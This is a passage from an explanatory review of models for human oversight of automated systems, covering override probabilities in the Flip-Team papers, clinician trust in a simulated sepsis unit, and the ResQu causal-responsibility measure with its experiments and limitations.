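Passing the threshold does not guarantee overrides, because Δ must also fall in the right range. Banik and Hovakimyan's companion paper, *Flip-Team*, uses a human switching cost of 0.35, which puts p* at 0.636. In its simulation, overriding first becomes the best choice when p is around 0.68. When p is 0.9, it is the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

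The same paper simulates keeping a car in its lane with p at 0.6 and reports a worst-case cost 18.65% below that of a machine always in control. With the switching costs used there, p* is 0.67, so overrides cannot have contributed to the reduction. Leaving the human in control throughout gives a worst-case cost only about 1% higher than Flip-Team's.

### The simulated drone

*Principled Authority Switching* tests the model on a simulated drone that has to descend to a target height. The task has 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The "human" is a control program that corrects errors quickly at a high cost, and the "machine" is one that corrects them slowly at a low cost. Banik and Hovakimyan set p by hand, at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last eight. They ran 1,000 simulations from random starting points.

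| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost is 6% lower than when the human is always in control and 11% lower than when the machine is always in control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which do not match the table. The text also gives the time under human control as 59% in two places. It describes the human as continuously requesting overrides early in the task, although p is then 0.3, half the threshold.

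The simple rule in the last row did worst, even though it switched about half as often as Flip-Team. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the result to unnecessary switches, but the number of switches can't explain it. Their timing may explain it, since switching carries a larger penalty when the drone is far from its target. The rule also used only one cut-off for a "large" error, and another might have done better.

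The simulation shows that switching can be worthwhile when two controllers have different strengths and the switching costs and p are known. It provides no evidence about people. The simulated descent lasts three seconds, while guidance for certifying airliners allows a pilot four seconds to detect a malfunction and react. Banik and Hovakimyan did not calibrate the model to real operators or run experiments with people, and they leave both to future work.

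### An estimator for a different probability

To estimate p in real use, the paper proposes repeating the task and looking at the runs in which the machine had control at a given step and did not offer it. The estimate is the fraction of those runs in which the human chose to override. Within a single run, a moving average would update the estimate after each step.

This estimates how often the human tries to take over, but p in the equations is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. An example with two invented drones shows how much the two can differ.

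| Out of 100 runs, at the same step | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator tries to take over | 20 | 80 |
| Attempt succeeds | 18 | 24 |
| Proposed estimate (attempts / runs) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| p in the equations (successes / attempts) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Share of runs in which the operator gains control | 0.18 | 0.24 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the proposed estimate would classify Drone A's override as unreliable, although it works nine times out of ten, and Drone B's as reliable, although it usually fails.

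The papers also explain p in different ways. *Principled Authority Switching* links it to the operator's trust and workload, while in *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan mention interface delays as one reason an attempt can fail. They describe an earlier model in *Flip Co-op* (2025), where they call p the "human intent probability" and note that it cannot be measured directly. They suggest there that p is below 1 because the human and the machine have different goals. But *Flip-Team* assumes identical goals, so by that explanation p should be 1. The definition matters in practice because the remedy for a low p could be a faster interface, a more attentive operator or agreement about the goal.

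The running example has at least four candidates for p. As before, suppose the agent goes ahead by itself after two minutes.

| Fraction | Value |
|---|---|
| Blocks attempted / all actions | 610 / 10,000 = 0.061 |
| Blocks attempted on wrong actions / wrong actions | 120 / 200 = 0.60 |
| Blocks in time / blocks attempted | 482 / 610 = 0.79 |
| Blocks of wrong actions in time / wrong actions | 90 / 200 = 0.45 |

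The proposed estimator gives 0.061, which is the override rate, but the equations require 0.79. A company that used the estimator would conclude that its operators almost never manage to intervene, when the figure is low mainly because the agent is usually right.

The operator's willingness to try does belong in the model, but in a different place. Let r be the chance that the operator tries when trying is worthwhile, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. If future costs are held fixed, the threshold becomes s ≥ h/(h + a), and r drops out. What r changes is the point at which the machine should offer control:

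Δ > [a + (1 − r)h] / (1 − rs)

With s at 0.9 and the paper's switching costs, the machine should wait to offer control until Δ exceeds 2.0 if the operator always tries to step in, but only until Δ exceeds 0.54 if the operator tries one time in five. The lower threshold assumes that an operator who rarely steps in unprompted still accepts control when the machine offers it, which a study would have to test separately.

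### Checking that a measurement fits the model

Anyone using a study's result in a model can detect such a mismatch by writing the result and the model's parameter as fractions. The equation containing the parameter shows what must already have happened for it to apply, which defines the denominator, and what then happens with that probability, which defines the numerator. The study's fraction depends on which cases were included in the denominator and which of those were counted in the numerator. If the two fractions are defined differently, the study measured something other than the parameter, even if both are described with the word "override".

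The probability has to cover the same length of time as the model's steps, too. Suppose an operator has a 60% chance of stepping in within a minute of an error. If that chance is spread evenly over the minute, it is only about 0.15% for each tenth of a second. Entering 0.60 in a model with steps of that length would make the modeled operator almost always react within half a second.

A related problem is that repeated attempts to take control may not be independent. If they are independent and each succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time. But if attempts fail because the override button is broken, the fifth is no more likely to work than the first. A study should therefore record every attempt and its result, since a log of only the successful takeovers would not show which case applies.

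In models of advice, the parameter can be easier to match to a measurement. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) defines a person's adherence level as the probability that they adopt a particular piece of advice in a particular situation. A researcher can estimate this by counting how often people follow that advice in that situation. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) proposes an algorithm that learns how often a person follows its recommendations as it makes them. A high adherence level doesn't show that people can tell good advice from bad.

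*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) argues that adherence can also change which advice is best. In an invented example, a two-step plan is worth 10 if someone follows both steps and nothing if they skip the second, while a simpler plan is always worth 7. If people always take the first step but take the second only 60% of the time, the two-step plan is worth 6 on average, so the machine should recommend the simpler one. A machine that evaluated each step separately would overlook that the first step's value depends on whether people take the second.

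### Trust in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the probability of an override to find out why a sequence of decisions failed. They simulate the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A simulated clinician then accepts the recommendation or chooses another treatment. The aim is to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them earlier.

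A trust parameter, μ, sets how often the clinician overrides the AI, with a higher μ meaning fewer overrides. It is the same in every situation, so the clinician overrides good and bad recommendations equally often (q1 = q0 in the running example). Overrides can still help because the clinician substitutes another treatment rather than only blocking the AI's. An algorithm computed the treatment choices of both the AI and the clinician, using no data from real clinicians. The AI learned from a slightly distorted version of the simulator.

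Suppose the AI recommended ventilation in round 3 and the patient later died, although a recommendation of vasopressors would probably have led to survival. That could be because vasopressors were the better treatment, or because the clinician would have acted differently afterwards. The agent-specific effect separates the clinician's part by comparing three versions of events:

- In the alternative version, the AI recommends vasopressors in round 3, and both the AI and the clinician then respond as they naturally would.
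- In the actual version, the AI recommends ventilation and the patient dies.
- In the mixed version, the AI makes all its actual recommendations, but the clinician takes the actions from the alternative version.

The clinician-specific effect is the probability of survival in the mixed version minus the probability of survival in the actual version, which is zero. An effect of 0.75 means the patient would have had a 75% chance of surviving if the clinician's actions alone had changed.

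The simulation includes chance events, such as whether a treatment works. To compare the versions fairly, Triantafyllou and colleagues work out which chance events are consistent with what happened, then replay them with different actions. This requires an assumption about how chance affects each outcome, which they cannot confirm from the data alone. The pattern of results was similar when they varied a key part of the assumption.

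The researchers examined 100 failed treatments for each value of the trust parameter μ and selected 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would have raised the probability of survival by at least 0.8. The average clinician-specific effect of changing an AI action fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. An older measure, the path-specific effect, could be positive even then, which makes little sense when the clinician accepts every AI action.

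At a μ of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions still had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. A recommendation that appears to have caused a death may therefore have mattered mainly because of how the clinician responded. An investigator who assumed the wrong μ could also attribute too much or too little of the failure to the clinician.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) goes further and divides an action's whole effect between the AI, the clinician and the patient's condition. In one simulated case, the patient would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI in round 10 and given vasopressors instead of ventilation. The later responses of the AI and the clinician account for 45.6% of the override's effect, and changes in the patient's condition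 account for 54.4%.

They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later responses should bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it, instead of all of it. But that figure depends on the assumed μ, which affects what the clinician would have done in later rounds. Anyone using it to judge a real clinician would first need evidence of how that clinician behaves.

### Replacing the trust parameter with data

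A study of clinicians suggests that a single μ is too simple. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four sepsis patients from hospital records, and showed them an AI's recommendations about intravenous fluids and vasopressors for three of the patients. Clinicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose the same treatment about 42% of the time, but clinicians who had not seen it chose that treatment 33% of the time.

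Someone who set μ to 0.42 would therefore be counting a lot of agreement that had nothing to do with trust. The difference of 9 percentage points could also be due to chance, as only 24 decisions came from clinicians who had not seen the AI's advice. The rates are not typical of ordinary work either, because Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

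The clinicians also used the advice in different ways. Seven never let it influence their decisions, while two always accepted at least part of it. Twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressors, or by changing the dose. One preferred to start with fluids and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A model with only "accept" and "override" cannot represent that decision, and because this AI works in four-hour steps, the log might show both treatments as given together.

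Clinicians who negotiated were also more willing to accept advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed stable. Suppose a clinician overrides 10% of recommendations for stable patients and 70% for patients who are getting worse, and that 80% of decisions concern stable patients. The average override rate is then 22%. A simulation that used this average everywhere would have the clinician accept 78% of recommendations for patients who are getting worse, instead of 30%.

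To replace μ, researchers would need to record the patient's condition, the AI's recommendation, the treatment the clinician chose and when they gave it. Some clinicians should see the same cases without the AI, to show how often clinicians would have chosen the recommended treatment anyway. The study should also follow each patient over several rounds, because a clinician whose patient has just got worse after following the AI's advice may be less likely to accept its next recommendation. With repeated decisions from enough clinicians, a hierarchical regression could estimate how overrides depend on the situation and how much they vary between clinicians.

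Finding out whether clinicians override bad advice more often than good would be harder, because experts often disagree about the best treatment for sepsis. Clinicians could instead treat simulated patients, for whom the simulator can calculate which treatment works best. Researchers could then plant recommendations that are wrong by that standard and estimate q1 and q0 separately. The results would be only as realistic as the simulator, but researchers could observe how clinicians respond instead of assuming it.

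## Measuring how much the operator adds to the outcome

Catch rates don't show how much the final decisions depend on the operator. This matters when a machine gives a verdict on every case and the operator usually agrees. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of the operator's share of the outcome, called causal responsibility.

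### Entropy and responsibility

The measure builds on entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X is the operator's action and p(x) is the probability of each option. If an operator acts in half of all cases, an outsider can do no better than chance at predicting the next case, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the operator acts in 90% of cases, prediction is easier and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the operator always acts, the entropy is zero.

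The conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows Y, the machine's classification. Causal responsibility is the share of the original uncertainty that remains:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together.

Suppose a machine raises an alarm in half of all cases, and the operator acts on 90% of the alarms and in 10% of the cases without one. The operator acts in half of all cases, so H(X), the uncertainty about whether the operator acts, is 1 bit. Once the outsider knows whether there was an alarm, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the operator's responsibility is 47%.

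Two later papers, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), misprint the second form of the equation, subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y). The error doesn't change the result in the example, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. If the machine raised an alarm in only 20% of cases, the correct formula would give 57% and the misprinted one 44%.

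An operator who always does what the machine indicates has a responsibility of 0%. Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapon operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise fire every time a light goes on. When responsibility is 100%, knowing the machine's classification doesn't help an outsider predict the operator's action at all.

Researchers can calculate the score from observed decisions. They can also use signal detection theory to predict it for an ideal operator, who knows their own accuracy and the machine's and combines the information from both in the best way. In the numerical example in Douer and Meyer's first paper, the ideal operator's responsibility falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity (d') is more than twice the operator's. It is 40 to 60% when both have the same high sensitivity, and 60 to 80% when both are equally poor, because a poor machine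 gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

The model predicts the same score for operators in the loop and on the loop, because it leaves out time and assumes that the operator always makes a choice.

### Sorting rectangles

Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students, who played the part of a quality inspector in a factory. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle. Defective items, 40% of the total, tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A small square turned red if an automatic system classified the item as defective and green if it classified it as intact. The student then accepted or rejected the item and found out immediately whether the decision was correct. Students gained 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 for rejecting an intact item, and lost 2 for accepting a defective one.

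The heights overlapped a lot for half of the students, giving them a d' of 1, and less for the other half, giving them a d' of 2.3. Every student worked with two systems, one with a d' of 1 (correct 69% of the time) and one with a d' of 2.3 (correct 87% of the time). The students judged 100 items with each system, and only the last 50 counted, which gave them time to learn.

| Student's d' | System's d' | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Best possible d' together | Achieved d' |
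|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

As predicted, responsibility was lower with the better system and higher for the students who could judge the items better. The big discrepancy is in the second row, where the students should have followed the coloured square almost every time but often overrode it because of a rectangle's height. This extra responsibility made the results worse. Their combined d' was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. If both kinds of error were equally common, they were right about 84% of the time, while the system alone would have been right about 87% of the time.

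Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability, since the heights at which they switched from accepting to rejecting depended too little on the colour of the square. The instructions may also have contributed. The students' stated mission was to rate and compare two systems the factory might buy, which gave them a reason to test a system against their own judgment. An operator who only had to sort items might override the system less.

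In a second experiment, 30 students with a d' of 1 used two systems that both had a d' of 2.3. One system was set to weigh the two kinds of error as the students did. The other was set to miss almost no defects. It caught 99.6% of defects but also showed red for 65% of intact items, so only about half of its red squares marked a defect.

According to the model, people should rely much less on the second system, even though it is just as good at telling the items apart. The predicted responsibility was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured values were 43% and 85%. With the second system, the students' combined d' was 1.0, no better than their d' without it, although 1.4 was possible. They did not trust the green square enough, even though it was right 99% of the time.

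Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured responsibility rose and fell together, with a correlation of .98. But the predictions were off by 17 percentage points on average, and by more than 30 in the two conditions where the system was much better than the student and had the same priorities. The model is therefore likely to underestimate people's responsibility when they work with a very good machine.

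The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, those with a d' of 1 gave an average rating of 2.5 with the better system and 4.3 with the weaker one. The group averages correlated at .94 with measured responsibility, but the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much the students had contributed.

Students judged another person's responsibility in much the same way as their own. In a later experiment, reported in Douer and Meyer (2022), *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, one person used the system while another watched, and the two again gave similar ratings overall. But users tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations, and observers gave too little weight to how good the system was.

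### Zero responsibility in a dairy

Douer and colleagues applied the model to the control room of an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can check the tank in person, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty.

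Each tank runs empty 4.8 times a day, so 99.975% of the alerts are correct. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank was empty was right 90% of the time. Even when an operator thinks the tank is full, the chance that it is empty after an alert is 99.78%. In that case, obeying the alert costs about 11 shekels on average and checking costs 748, so the best policy is to obey every alert. Under that policy, the alert determines what the operator does, and the operator's responsibility is zero.

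Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five employees. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control room operator among the five employees thought this action was mostly correct and the operator's responsibility was low. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar scores. In another incident, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check the tank, causing a delay. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker considered the operator responsible for that too. The researchers describe these answers as anecdotal and warn that operators may be blamed for outcomes even when they were right to trust a reliable system.

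The supervisor did have a reasonable argument. In the first incident, the operator could have asked the supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was out of the room. The calculation includes only two responses, flushing the tank or checking it in person. If a phone call would settle the matter, it is worth making whenever the operator doubts an alert and the call costs less than about 11 shekels. Adding that option means that obeying every alert is no longer the best policy and the calculated responsibility is no longer zero.

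### Judging a single decision

The dairy employees were judging one incident, while the score of zero is an average over all alerts. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) keep the average for repeated past decisions and add two measures for single events.

The first shows how much the operator's own information contributed to the conclusion. It starts with three estimates of the same probability, based on the machine's output alone, on the operator's observation alone, and on both combined. The operator's share is

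distance(combined, machine alone) / [distance(combined, machine alone) + distance(combined, operator alone)]

where the distance (the Jensen–Shannon distance) is 0 for identical probability distributions and at most 1. In the paper's example, a system reports a signal, which by itself makes a signal 72% likely. The operator's own observation suggests only 1%, and the two combined give 8%. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, and the operator's share is 79%.

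The second measure shows how reasonable the chosen action was:

reasonableness = exp(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

In the example, the operator dismisses the system's report. With a signal only 8% likely, dismissing the report is worth 7.6 on average and accepting it is worth −8.4. Dismissing the report is therefore the best choice and scores 100%, even though the signal turns out to be real.

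A weakness of this formula is that its result depends on the unit of value. Suppose that in the running example an action has a 3% chance of being wrong. Blocking it costs 1.94 euros on average and approving it costs 3.00, so approving it has a reasonableness of 35%. The same decision scores almost zero if the company counts in cents and 99.9% if it counts in thousands of euros. An investigator would have to choose the unit and justify it before looking at the case.

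All of the average scores assume that the operator and the machine don't change. Saad and Meyer (2023) drop this assumption in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*. In their model, even a very accurate machine is unlikely to change a very accurate operator's mind. They also find that responsibility is sensitive to changes in the operator's ability, for example through fatigue, and call this a "Responsibility Cliff".

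### High scores for useless operators

The ResQu formula doesn't take into account whether the operator's decisions are right. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as based on the variability that the human introduces. An operator who decides by tossing a coin introduces a lot of variability and scores 100%, because the machine's classification doesn't help to predict the coin toss. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores zero, because the recommendation fully predicts the decision.

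The score is useless in the running example as it stands. The agent's verdict is always to carry out the action it proposes, so knowing the verdict removes no uncertainty about the outcome. Any operator who sometimes blocks an action therefore scores 100%, and the score is undefined for an operator who never does, because the formula divides zero by zero.

The score becomes informative if the operator also sees whether the automatic check from the earlier cost comparison flagged the action. That check flags 45% of wrong actions and 3% of right ones. The table uses the same costs as before, including 0.50 euros per review, but leaves out the small cost of the check. It assumes that the operator finds flagged and unflagged errors equally hard to recognise.

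| Operator (invented) | Responsibility | Expected loss per 10,000 actions, in euros | Potential value of the operator's decisions, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks exactly what the check flags | 0% | 16,588 | 0 |
| Ignores the check, with q1 = 0.60 and q0 = 0.05 | 99% | 13,980 | 5,649 |
| Blocks 6.1% at random | 100% | 24,976 | 0 |
| Blocks what the check flags and judges the rest as before | 68% | 10,939 | 5,649 |

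The operator with the highest responsibility does the most damage, and the best operator scores well below two of the others.

The last column follows a method from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It shows how much better the best achievable result is with both the check's verdict and the operator's decision than with the verdict alone. This difference is the most the operator's decisions could add, before subtracting the cost of the reviews. The decisions of the operator who ignores the check could add as much as those of the best operator, but the company loses part of that value because nobody combines them with the check's verdicts.

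Low scores can mislead too. If an operator overrides a machine once in 10,000 cases, the responsibility score is a fraction of a percent, even if each override prevents an accident that would have cost a million euros. Entropy depends on how often the operator departs from the machine, not on what is at stake.

Researchers also cannot tell from the score whether an operator copied the machine or agreed with it independently. The operator with a responsibility of 47% might follow most of the alarms, but an operator who never looks at them could get a similar score. If that operator and the machine were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, they would still agree in about 90% of cases, and the score would be about 45%. To tell these operators apart, researchers need a comparison group that decides without the machine, as in the experiments on automation bias.

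### When to report the score

The coin-tosser is less of a problem for the predicted score, because an ideal operator overrides the machine only when that improves the expected result. But real operators also override the machine by mistake, and the measured score includes those overrides.

Douer and Meyer use causal responsibility to describe the operator's average unique contribution, and write that they "do not prescribe, recommend or criticize" particular ways of involving people. But they assume that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility, and they are mainly concerned with operators who are formally required to decide but hardly influence the outcome. For example, the EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation could appear to comply by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends, and a causal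 responsibility score near zero would show that the employee changes little.

The score measures causal responsibility, which George and colleagues treat as necessary but not sufficient for blame or legal liability. Both also depend on what the person knew and why they acted.

A company that claims a person makes the real decision should report the score if its machine gives a varying verdict of its own. It should also report the expected loss with and without the operator, the catch rate, and the needless-intervention rate. If the score is near zero and the operator does not reduce the loss, the company is paying for a formality. It could give the operator information that the machine lacks, or stop describing the arrangement as human oversight. If the score is high but the operator increases the loss, as the students who overrode the better system did, the company should find out which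 overrides add to the loss before it gives the operator more influence.
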